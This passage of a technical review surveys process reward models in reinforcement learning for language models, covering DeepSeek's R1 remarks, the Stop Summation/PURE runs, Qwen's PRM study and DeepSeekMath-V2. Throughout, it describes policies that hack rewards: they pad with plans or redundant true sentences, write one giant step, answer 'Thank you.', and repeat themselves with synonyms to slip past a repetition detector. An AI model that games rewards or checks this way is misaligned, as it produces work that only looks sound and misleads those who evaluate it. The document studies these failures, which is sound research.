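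A guarantee about the best policy also doesn't mean that training will reach it. In 32-update runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Singh and colleagues centred their sampled step rewards within each response, much as the simpler alternative does, and added them to the credit from the answer reward. When the step rewards had a weight of 1 or less, the result was equivalent to using the answer reward alone, to within 3 points. With a weight of 5, greedy accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent, nearly the same drop as in the 2024 run.

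The policy's output became much more random, and the policy moved about 30 times as far from the starting model, by KL divergence, as in the low-weight runs. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimization. Padding can't have been the cause, since response length stayed within 1 percent of that in the low-weight runs. The reward didn't point in the wrong direction either, since its updates continued to agree closely with a separate estimate of what would improve accuracy. The 1999 theorem doesn't strictly cover their method, because they added the centred values directly to each token's credit instead of treating them as rewards to sum over later steps. Still, the run shows that a step reward can ruin a policy even when there is no PRM to exploit and no incentive to write more.

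Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with a reward derived from potentials. Their grader estimates h, the probability that a step is the one where the solution first goes irreparably wrong. The reward for the step is log(1 − h), which is never positive, so padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise its total reward. For example, ten steps with a 5 percent risk each add up to −0.51, and twenty add up to −1.03. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities that each step is sound, which is how Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions in 2023.

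With this reward, accuracy kept rising throughout their run without an answer check. The policy reached 77.8 percent on MATH500, against 76.2 for the answer reward alone and 80.4 for the two together. The group cites the 1999 theorem in support, but the theorem can't explain the success. Without an answer reward, the original reward is zero everywhere and every policy is equally good, so if shaping kept them equally good, the policy would have nothing to learn. The policy learns because the final potential stays in the total, which makes the return the grader's estimate, on a log scale, of the probability that the answer is right. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) similarly uses step bonuses that add up to a grader's score for the finished response. Both designs remove the direct reward for length, but a policy could still gain reward by writing text that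 the grader overrates.

Other researchers have dropped the sum altogether, as *Stop Summation* (2025) did with minimum credit.

### True sentences that add nothing

Padding can appear even when steps get no credit for the steps after them. Nie, Deng and colleagues trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a supplied text (*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, February 2026). Their PRM checked whether the text supported each sentence of the reasoning. If the final answer was correct, a supported sentence earned 1 and an unsupported one −1. If the answer was wrong, every sentence earned −1.

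The models learned to write sentences that were true but uninformative. In one example, the model had to say whether *Wild City* or *Codine* had the director who was born earlier. It identified the directors as Ringo Lam and Henri Colpi, then restated this in paragraph-length variations, remarking about twenty times that one fact "aligns" with another. It gave each birth date once, in the middle, but never compared them, and it ended by naming the directors again.

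Unlike the emoji and stray words of 2024, these sentences were fluent and accurate. The PRM checked whether each sentence was supported but, as in 2024, not whether the answer needed it. Training also assigned credit differently. Each token received its own sentence's reward minus the group average, so an extra sentence added nothing to the credit of earlier ones. But a redundant sentence that earned a reward of 1 was still above average whenever other sentences in the group earned less, and training then made it more likely.

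Nie and colleagues responded with an information-gain penalty. A second model measures how similar each sentence is to the ones before it. If a sentence's similarity to any earlier one exceeds 0.9, it loses part of its reward, and the loss grows each time the response returns to the same earlier sentence. During training, the detector flagged such redundancy at rates of 10 to 16 percent, depending on the model. Nie and colleagues also penalized literal repetition of word sequences. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a related defence against policies that "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. The grader flags circular reasoning, and the response loses 0.3 points unless it reaches the exact answer.

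Removing the information-gain penalty lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer score only slightly, from 62.3 to 61.1. The score measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing the penalty for literal repetition lowered the score to 54.7. Neither change caused a collapse, and both versions scored well above the starting model's 44.9.

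## January 2025: what DeepSeek and other developers said

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One paragraph of that paper, probably the most quoted case against PRMs, states that using a PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, but DeepSeek published no results from the runs behind the claim.

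### Three objections in one paragraph

DeepSeek discussed process reward models (PRMs) in a section on unsuccessful attempts from the early stages of the project. It called PRMs a reasonable method but listed three limitations. First, it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, "once a model-based PRM is introduced, it inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline.

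DeepSeek acknowledged that a process reward model is good at reranking a model's top responses and can help guide a search. But in its large-scale reinforcement learning experiments, it found these advantages "limited compared to the additional computational overhead". It also cautioned that its failures do not show that the methods it tried are incapable of producing effective reasoning models.

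This conclusion is hard to reconcile with "inevitably", because a developer whose runs had all collapsed would be unlikely to describe the advantages of a PRM as limited. The wording could describe runs in which the PRM helped a little until the policy began to exploit it, but it could also describe runs in which the PRM helped a little throughout and used too much compute. DeepSeek cared about compute, and a PRM would have added another network to a training loop from which GRPO had removed one.

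The first two objections apply more strongly to R1 than to the models of 2023. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, directly from a base model, with one programmed reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. During training, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its own work. In one published response, it squares both sides of an equation, stops, writes that this is an "aha moment", and starts again. Step labels work poorly on this kind of writing, because human and automatic labels will often disagree about an error that the model goes on to correct.

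DeepSeek later made a related argument about the network that PPO trains to predict returns. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek pointed out that the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote. A PRM trained on automatic labels has to make much the same prediction.

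### The hacking curve in the *Nature* version

Elsewhere in the January paper, DeepSeek wrote more cautiously that a learned reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, and gave this as its reason for using none in R1-Zero, either for outcomes or for steps. Neither statement comes with the size of the policy, the PRM's training data, the number of updates or the accuracy reached. The sentence with "inevitably" cites only a 2022 study of over-optimized reward models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Their reward models scored whole responses, so the study can't show that step scores in particular lead to hacking.

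DeepSeek kept the paragraph in the *Nature* supplement, including the word "inevitably". It also added a section on reward hacking, with a training curve for a helpfulness reward model built from comparisons of complete answers. Over about 700 updates, the reward rises while the policy solves fewer problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. None of the supplement's sixteen figures shows a run with a process reward model.

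Even for helpfulness, the curve is only modest evidence of reward hacking. Its accuracy axis runs from 28 to 36 percent, so accuracy fell by at most eight points. The reward also measures helpfulness while the test measures programming skill, and a policy could gain the first while losing some of the second, which would be forgetting rather than hacking. DeepSeek attributed the decline to flaws in the reward model, but confirming that would require an independent measure of helpfulness, such as human ratings.

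### How far to trust "inevitably"

DeepSeek's claim is testimony from people who were well placed to know. The core contributors to R1 included Peiyi Wang, who had led the work on automatic step labels, and Zhihong Shao, the lead author of *DeepSeekMath*. Both had published gains from process rewards, and neither had an obvious reason to understate their value. However, when the R1 paper compares its approach with those two projects, it criticizes them for depending on supervised data that takes a long time to gather, and does not mention reward hacking in that comparison.

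The claim is also more plausible for R1 than it would have been for the early runs, because R1's style of training lets the policy drift much further. The supplement gives the settings for a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained in the same way:

| Setting | DeepSeek's 2024 GRPO runs | 32B model trained like R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768 |

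DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates. The KL penalty therefore restrained the policy within each stretch of 400 updates but not over the whole run. The run lasted more than 10,000 updates of 512 responses each, or over five million in total. A fixed PRM would have had to grade text that was moving steadily away from the solutions it was trained on, so it is reasonable to expect hacking.

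DeepSeek's "inevitably" is too strong as a claim about all PRMs. The three projects of 2022 to early 2024 reported no collapse, and the remedies that Gao and colleagues tested prevented it for all five epochs of their runs. Better support for DeepSeek's claim came in April 2025, when another team reported that its runs with a PRM as the only reward always ended in reward hacking.

Model size may also have confounded DeepSeek's PRM results. The company reported that early in the project it tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one. As their responses grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves, and they made no meaningful progress on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. DeepSeek blamed the models' limited capacity. It also tried PRMs in the early stages, but did not specify on which models. If it used the same small ones, some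 of what it saw may have had little to do with the PRM.

For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human-written data and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of updates. The revised paper explains that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. DeepSeek also accepted using a language model to judge whether an answer matched a reference, and described this as robust against hacking when answers are short and well defined. It therefore objected to long training against a grader that has no reference answer, which is a narrower position than the one usually attributed to it.

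The broader version of DeepSeek's claim spread with R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the model "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) and suggested that it might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (October 2026) still listed "inevitably leads to reward hacking" among the reasons DeepSeek had dropped PRMs.

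In its answer to a study question about why R1 has no PRM, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a policy can learn to write incorrect steps that the PRM scores as correct, and that self-correction would not emerge under step-by-step rewards. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither appears in DeepSeek's paragraph on PRMs. The guide also gives GRPO's comparison of responses within a group as a reason R1 could do without step rewards, but this is a weak reason because DeepSeek had combined GRPO with step scores a year earlier.

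### Developers who did not report hacking

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, presented its Kimi k1.5 model in the same month as R1. It reported state-of-the-art reasoning results from a deliberately simple form of reinforcement learning, without more complex techniques such as PRMs, tree search and value functions. These results are evidence that a strong reasoning model does not need a PRM, but they don't show what happens to a policy trained on one, although people often cite the two models together as evidence against step rewards.

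The Qwen team at Alibaba was still building PRMs. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how well these models ranked solutions and located errors. They did not report using the models to train a policy, but their results support DeepSeek's second objection, that judging a step is hard.

They compared three sources of step labels: Wang and colleagues' method, which checks whether a second model can still reach the right answer from each step; a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step directly; and PRM800K, the human-labelled collection. They used each resulting PRM to pick the best of eight solutions, and tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score, from 0 to 100, combines accuracy on flawed solutions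 with accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best of eight, percent correct | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions by a second model | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labellers | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests ranked the three PRMs in opposite orders, and the one that was worst at finding errors was the best at picking solutions. None beat majority voting, which scored 66.2 percent. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attributed the reversal to the ranking test, which counts picking a solution with the right answer as a success even if some of its steps are faulty. This gives an advantage to a PRM that overlooks the faults. The researchers also found that several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of responses, so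 these PRMs were working largely as outcome graders.

A PRM trained on Wang and colleagues' original data accepted 95 percent of the correct solutions to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, but located the first error in only 4 percent of the flawed ones. Such a PRM probably gives high scores to nearly every intermediate step. In reinforcement learning that sums these scores, extra steps would then raise the total reward whether or not they are sound. The ranking tests that developers had relied on would not reveal this problem.

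The Qwen team improved its labels by keeping only the roughly 40 percent of solutions for which the completions and the judge agreed on where the error was. With more data filtered this way, its final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and picked a correct solution 67.6 percent of the time. Among solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step, which checking the answer would not detect, it located the error in 53.9 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for Wang and colleagues' PRM.

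### DeepSeek returns to judging the reasoning

In November 2025, DeepSeek again trained a policy on a learned judgement of its reasoning. The task was to write proofs, which often have no final answer to check, so an answer reward was of little use. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model as a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a single score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier is not a PRM, because it does not score each step. A longer proof therefore earns nothing for its length, and each added step is another place where the verifier may find a fault.

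The verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored, and its reward depended on how close its score came to theirs. It could therefore be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score while listing flaws that did not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The rise alone is weak evidence that the analyses improved, because the verifier had been trained to increase the same rating.

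The policy, or proof generator, has to write a proof and then assess it in the same format as the verifier. As long as it keeps to that format, its reward is:

**reward = 0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) · (rating of the self-assessment)**

When the verifier scores a proof 0, the generator receives nothing if it rates the proof 1, but 0.24 if it rates the proof 0 and describes the flaws accurately. When the verifier scores a proof 0.5, an accurate self-assessment brings the total to 0.62, while a self-rating of 1 brings it to at most 0.50. The formula therefore gives the generator more reward for reporting known errors than for hiding them. It doesn't protect against errors the verifier misses, since a convincing but false proof that the generator rates 1 can still receive the full reward.

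The main protection against such proofs is to keep retraining the grader, which DeepSeek had called a burden in January. As the generator improved, Shao and colleagues collected new proofs that the verifier might misjudge in a single attempt. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a problem. If enough analyses with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score as its label. If no reported problem held up, its label was 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

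This works only if repeated attempts catch errors that a single attempt misses. If the verifier misses an error every time, the flawed proof would enter the new training data as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept the error. Shao and colleagues did not publish a plot of verifier and expert scores over the course of training, which would directly show whether the two diverged. They also used their own verifier to compare the generator with models from OpenAI and Google on 91 in-house problems, which favours the generator because it was trained to score well with that verifier.

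Their contest results are better evidence, because mathematicians graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. For each problem, DeepSeek started with 64 candidate proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, until one passed all 64 of its checks. The mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. Their grades show that the verifier could still identify good proofs after training when DeepSeek ran it dozens of times per proof, but the reward in training came from a much less thorough check.

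## April 2025: collapse at step 25, and a later one at step 270

DeepSeek claimed that PRMs "inevitably" lead to reward hacking but published no training curves to support this. In April 2025, Jie Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tencent published some in *Stop Summation*. They trained the same model on the same step scores, combined in two different ways. When they summed the scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. When they used only the lowest score in each response, a method they named PURE, training remained stable for about 270 updates before the policy learned to exploit the PRM anyway. *Stop Summation* calls summation the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, but its results support only the narrower claim that summation explains why the first collapse came so early, not why the policy could exploit the PRM at all.

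### The grader and the runs

The team built its PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and trained it on the human-labelled PRM800K collection. According to the model card, *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B*, they counted neutral steps as positive, as Lightman and colleagues had done. Each score is the probability that the step is correct minus the probability that it is incorrect, so scores run from −1 to 1. Double line breaks separate the steps in a solution.

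This was a good PRM by the tests of the time. It scored 57.5 on the error-finding test ProcessBench, a point above the Qwen team's PRM trained on the same human labels. When it picked one of 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, its choice was correct 62.6 percent of the time, against 57.4 percent for majority voting. It also came third among open PRMs on PRMBench, a more detailed test of error detection. Its weakest category was simplicity, which tests whether a PRM detects redundant or circular steps. It scored 52.2 for simplicity, compared with 70.2 for soundness, and three of the four other PRMs in the comparison had the same weakness.

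The policies were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They trained on about 8,000 MATH problems from the three hardest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. Each update used 512 rollouts, eight for each of 64 problems. The baseline for each rollout came from the other seven for the same problem, a method called RLOO (for "leave one out"). The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, the same as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero-style run, so it did little to keep the policy near its starting point.

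The team compared three rewards: step scores alone, the answer reward alone, and a mixture of the two. In the mixture, every problem had step scores, but only a random tenth of the problems, about 800, had a reference answer. A correct answer to one of those problems earned 1 point.

### How summing rewards a plan

*Stop Summation* illustrates the problem with a real rollout of nine steps. In the first three steps, the model describes an approach, and in the other six it attempts a solution, making several errors. The PRM scored the steps sensibly, with negative values for the wrong ones. The table shows the credit each step then received, excluding the baseline and the KL penalty. The last column shows the credit under PURE's alternative, at the setting the team used in training.

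| Step | Purpose | PRM score | Summed credit | Minimum credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
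| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

Although the solution failed, summed credit was positive for all three planning steps and negative for all six solving steps. Step 4, a solving step, had a PRM score of 0.90, but its credit was negative because the errors after it outweighed that score. An update with this credit makes planning more likely and calculation less likely.

The response would have received a higher total reward if it had stopped after the plan, since its first three scores add up to 2.71 and all its scores add up to 2.54. Solving the problem correctly in six more steps, each scored 0.9, would have raised the total to 8.11. Six more planning steps at 0.9 would have given the same total with much less risk of an error.

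Planning steps score well because they contain little that could be wrong. The model card gives the example of a word problem about pink and white flamingos, where the right answer is 24 but the solution gives 30. The first step, which only restates the question and proposes to break it down, scores 0.80. The second step miscounts the pink flamingos but still scores 0.19, which counts as correct under the card's rule. The next step builds on the miscount and scores −0.06, and the wrong final answer scores 0.08. The total is about 1.00, the same reward the team gave for a correct final answer, and four fifths of it comes from the first step.

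### Taking the lowest score instead

When responses are ranked, each one is usually scored by its lowest step score or by the product of its step scores. PURE brings training into line with this by using the minimum. In a February 2025 blog post reporting the first results, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explained that they chose the minimum over the product because two negative scores multiply to a positive one (two bad steps at −0.5 each would give 0.25) and because the product shrinks towards zero when there are many steps.

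The objective in training becomes:

**maximize the average, over responses, of min(r₁, r₂, …, r_n)**

Here r₁ to r_n are the step scores of one response. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that step's score as its credit, on the reasoning that the earlier steps led the policy there. Later steps get zero credit, since they no longer affect the result.

The team implemented this by changing the scores before the usual code adds them up:

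**new score for step i = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)]**

The fraction is a weight that grows as the score falls. The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour low scores. When T is close to zero, the lowest-scoring step gets nearly all the weight. The team set T to 0.1, which turns scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 into almost exactly 0, 0 and −0.2. The response therefore gets a total reward of −0.2, instead of the 1.5 that plain addition would give.

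In the nine-step example, the response earns −0.66, close to its lowest score of −0.70, and the planning steps no longer benefit from their own high scores. The version printed in *Stop Summation* uses a temperature of 1 and has smaller credits, with the largest reduction on step 5, the first wrong step.

With an exact minimum, the return lies between −1 and 1 however many steps the policy writes. This removes the reward for padding that ruined Gao and colleagues' runs in October 2024. It also gives the policy an incentive to write fewer steps, because an extra step can't raise the minimum but might lower it.

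### Collapse in the first fifth of the data

With summed credit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, after about 12,800 rollouts, having seen 1,600 of the 8,000 problems once each. At step 80 its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. The team's published training records, *Logs of PURE*, show the sharp change slightly later, at step 30. By step 300, the PRM reward had risen while the policy solved almost none of its training problems. These curves meet the definition of divergence, and ordinary instability is unlikely to explain them.

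The mixed run, which also had answer rewards, collapsed at the same step, but its answer reward was weak. By step 25, only about 160 of the problems used had come with a reference answer. A correct answer added 1 point to the return, and a few good-looking steps could add more than that. In Gao and colleagues' failed run, every problem had an answer reward, worth 5 points.

With minimum credit, both kinds of run were stable past step 200. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks, in percent.

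| Policy | Before training | Answer reward alone | Step scores alone | Step scores and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as a full set of reference answers. Runs with step scores needed about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH500, but the compute saving is smaller because each update also requires running the PRM.

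The headline score of 53.3 depends heavily on AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems. The mixed run solved 33 of them, and the run on step scores alone solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, all three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B average between 45 and 46 percent. The mixture also led by 2 to 3 points for the other two policies, so it probably does help, but less than it appears to from the headline score.

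The team also varied the temperature on Qwen2.5-7B with the mixed reward. Temperatures of 0.01, which comes closer to a true minimum, and 1 both scored 42.8, while 0.1 scored 45.6. But the row for 0.1 is identical on every benchmark to the row for step scores alone in the main results, so one of the two may be mislabelled. If the 0.1 score is correct, it could mean that a softened minimum works best.

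### The slower failure

The run that used only step scores diverged at training step 270, after about 138,000 rollouts. The PRM reward went up while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The team saw this in every experiment that used only step scores and concluded that reward hacking is inevitable in that setting, though "algorithmic adjustments" can delay it. The mixed run, with its 800 reference answers, stayed stable for all 500 updates.

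The accuracy table does not show the failure because it reports the best checkpoint from each run. Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every fifty updates, and they acknowledge that the one reported for the model trained only on step scores was saved before the hacking began. They could not have known which checkpoint to keep without reference answers.

A later rerun suggests that 270 updates is not typical. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used PURE's code, with minimum credit and the same batch size, to compare two PRMs. Both started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained on the solutions in PRM800K. One learned from the human labels, and the other from a language model's own estimates of where each solution first goes wrong. The table shows when policies trained on step scores alone began to hack the reward.

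| Policy | PRM trained on human labels | PRM trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | around update 30 | around update 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | before update 50 | no hacking in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | after several hundred updates | no hacking in 532 updates |

With human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed almost as fast under minimum credit as it had under summed credit in 2025. The rerun used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, twice that of PURE's runs on step scores alone. Doubling the learning rate might move the start of hacking from step 270 to around step 135, but it would hardly explain a collapse before step 50. The PRMs also differed in size and starting model, and neither group tested how much those differences mattered.

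Using a tenth of the reference answers did not reliably prevent collapse in the rerun either. With the human-label PRM and the mixed reward, one of three runs on Qwen2.5-7B failed before reaching its first checkpoint at update 50. Gadetsky and colleagues list no results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with that PRM because hacking began too quickly for them to evaluate the model.

The PRM trained without labels also weakens the claim that hacking is inevitable. Two policies trained on its scores alone for about 272,000 rollouts, nearly twice as many as PURE's run had used when it diverged, and showed no sign of hacking. This PRM was worse at finding errors than PURE's, averaging about 48 on ProcessBench compared with 57.5. Gadetsky and colleagues suspect that learning without labels kept it from overfitting to the quirks of a particular labelling scheme, but they have not established the cause.

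### Plans, one giant step, and "Thank you."

*Stop Summation* sorts the hacked outputs into three types. Models trained with summed credit learned to plan without solving. One published response sets out to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12. It has seven steps with headings such as "Explore Angle Relationships Using Multiple-Angle Identities". It quotes several correct identities but never substitutes numbers into them, and the last step recommends adding up the results "to arrive at the final numerical value".

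These plans look much more like real reasoning than the stray words and emoji that Gao and colleagues' policy produced, possibly because the PRMs score on different scales. Gao and colleagues' PRM gave only positive scores. A PRM whose scores go down to −1 can penalize filler, so the policy has to find idle steps that score well. The team also notes that learning the style of high-scoring steps can be useful, since habits like checking and backtracking improve reasoning.

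The second type is an answer written as one giant step. In the published example, a triangle PQR has PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32, and the task is to find the median from Q, which is 30. The policy places the triangle on a coordinate grid with QR equal to 32 instead of 34, works through the midpoint and distance formulas at length, and gets √545, or about 23.3. The response contains no double line break, so the PRM scored it as one step.

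The team traced this behaviour to the baseline. One version of their code took the average score per step in the other responses and subtracted it from the score of each step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each total 0.5. A ten-step response loses 0.1 ten times and ends at −0.5, while a one-step response loses it once and ends at 0.4. The policy therefore learned to avoid double line breaks. The team switched to a baseline that subtracts the same total amount however many steps a response has.

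The baseline can't be the whole story, though. In the rerun, Qwen2.5-7B also ended up writing single steps when it trained on the PRM without labels, presumably with the corrected baseline, since Gadetsky and colleagues kept PURE's settings. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, the policy explained that the absolute value leads to two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and stopped there. Minimum credit is enough to encourage this, because a response with one sound step has no other step that could lower its score. (A policy trained in 2026 likewise ended up writing a single sentence.)

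The third type is an answer that contains no solution, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. This was the most common outcome when the team trained on step scores alone, and the collapse at step 270 was of this type. In the rerun, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the human-label PRM collapsed the same way by around update 30, when it began to answer with little more than line breaks.

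The team attributes this failure to the architecture of PRMs, which process a solution from left to right and score each step without access to later ones. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and the PRM has to score it without information about whether more steps will follow. The team therefore calls this failure inevitable for current PRMs. It recommends adding some answer rewards, and suggests that a PRM that generates a written evaluation before scoring might also help.

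This explanation is incomplete. The rerun's two PRMs had the same architecture and read solutions in the same order, but only the one trained on human labels rewarded empty replies, so training data evidently matters too. Developers could also mark the end of a response and train the PRM to give a low score to one that ends without an answer, without changing the reading order.

Minimum credit probably contributed as well. If the PRM scores "Thank you." at 0.9, a ten-step solution can beat it only if all ten steps score above 0.9. Under summed credit, ten steps at 0.7 would total 7 and win easily. So PURE removed the incentive to write the plans but made empty answers more attractive. The collapse may have taken until step 270 because a model rarely answers a mathematics problem with "Thank you.", and training can't reinforce a response until the policy has sampled it.

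### Was summation the main cause?

The conference version of *Stop Summation*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, calls summation the "primary cause" of reward hacking with PRMs. The comparison behind this claim is a good one. With the same policy and the same PRM, replacing the sum with the minimum moved the failure from step 25 to step 270. But the training logs contain another experiment, which did not make it into the paper's main results. When the team gave the mixed run reference answers for all 8,000 problems instead of 800, summed credit was stable too. These are all the combinations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with average benchmark scores where training succeeded:

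| Problems with a reference answer | Summed credit | Minimum credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | collapse at step 25 | 49.3, then divergence at step 270 |
| 800 | collapse at step 25 | 53.3 |
| 8,000 | 51.2 | 50.9 |

The choice between summed and minimum credit decided the outcome only in the middle row. With all the reference answers available (bottom row), it made no measurable difference, and the summed run survived. With none (top row), the policy hacked the reward under both rules, though at different speeds. These results would not be expected if summation were the main cause of hacking. It is fairer to say that the PRM's errors make hacking possible, that the credit rule affects which errors the policy exploits and how soon, and that enough reference answers can keep the policy from gaining from hacking.

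Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed even with an answer reward on every problem, so the bottom row doesn't show that summed credit is safe in general. Their step scores were all positive, which may again explain the difference.

*Logs of PURE* also reports a mixed run that used minimum credit and only 80 reference answers. It scored 48.3, compared with 53.3 for the run with 800 answers, and most of the gap again comes from AMC23. The team concluded that more answers do not automatically give better results. This is encouraging for developers with few reference answers, but *Logs of PURE* does not report whether the run with 80 answers would have stayed stable for as long as the one with 800.

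Outside evidence supports the idea that adding up separate scores is risky. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examined a different kind of training, in which a grader checks each response against a list of written criteria and the reward adds up the results. The appropriateness of the responses collapsed there too. Grouping the criteria without rewording them helped, as did having the grader score the whole list at once. Halving the maximum response length, adding a KL penalty and changing the criteria's weights did not help. In the variants that helped, no criterion earned reward separately.

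In runs that Zhang and colleagues trained without an answer reward, PURE beat the ordinary PRM by about 5 points on average over six benchmarks. It trailed their own reward, under which no step can score above zero, by about 6 points. Their reward also sums the step scores, yet it outperformed PURE's minimum, so summing may matter less than whether a policy can raise the total by adding harmless steps.

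### Five updates from repetition to collapse

*Stop Summation* also reports a different kind of collapse, in a run that trained Qwen2.5-7B with minimum credit and the mixed reward but doubled the step scores. The run was healthy for 360 updates. Some responses were long and repetitive, but these all had wrong answers, so the answer reward discouraged them.

At step 361, a few long, repetitive responses reached the right answer for the first time. The answer check accepted them, and training made that style more likely. Four updates later, at step 365, rewards and accuracy fell sharply. By then the policy had sampled about 187,000 rollouts, only about 2,600 of which came from the last five updates. Over the following updates, both correct and incorrect responses grew longer and more repetitive, and more of them reached the 8,192-token limit.

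The team tried to stop this by detecting repetition. Their detector compares the text from different starting points and measures how long the wording stays the same. For example, in "to be or not to be", the text from the first word and the text from the fifth both begin with "to be". The team counted a score above 0.2 as highly repetitive, and gave any response with the right answer that scored higher 0 points instead of 1.

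Training collapsed anyway. The policy began to repeat itself using near-synonyms, which the detector could not match. The penalty was also mild, because a repetitive response lost only its point for the right answer and kept its doubled step scores. If this run used the standard mixture, nine in ten problems gave no point for a right answer, so the penalty had no effect on them.

It is unclear how much the PRM contributed to this. The immediate trigger was the answer check, which rewards a right answer regardless of the text around it. The PRM scores that text and might have penalized the repetition, but the team says it didn't because its training data contained no such writing. That explanation is consistent with the PRM's poor score for detecting redundancy before any of these runs began.

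The softened minimum may have slightly rewarded the policy for repeating itself. With an exact minimum, repeating a good step does not raise the return. At a temperature of 0.1, each good step still has a little weight, which adds up over many repetitions. If the worst step scores 0.3 and the response repeats a step scored 0.9 a hundred times, the return rises from 0.3 to about 0.42. Doubling the step scores doubles this gain. The paper does not examine the effect, and it would matter only if the repeated text contained double line breaks.

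Two things suggest that the policy was not mainly exploiting the PRM. First, the rewards fell together with accuracy, whereas in a hacked run the PRM reward keeps rising. By the definitions used for the other runs, this was a collapse without divergence. Second, small models may fall into repetition because they lack capacity, as DeepSeek believed its early ones had. The closest comparison in *Stop Summation* is the run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on the answer reward alone. The paper mentions no collapse in that run, which is some evidence that the PRM contributed to this one, but that run also had ten times as many reference answers.

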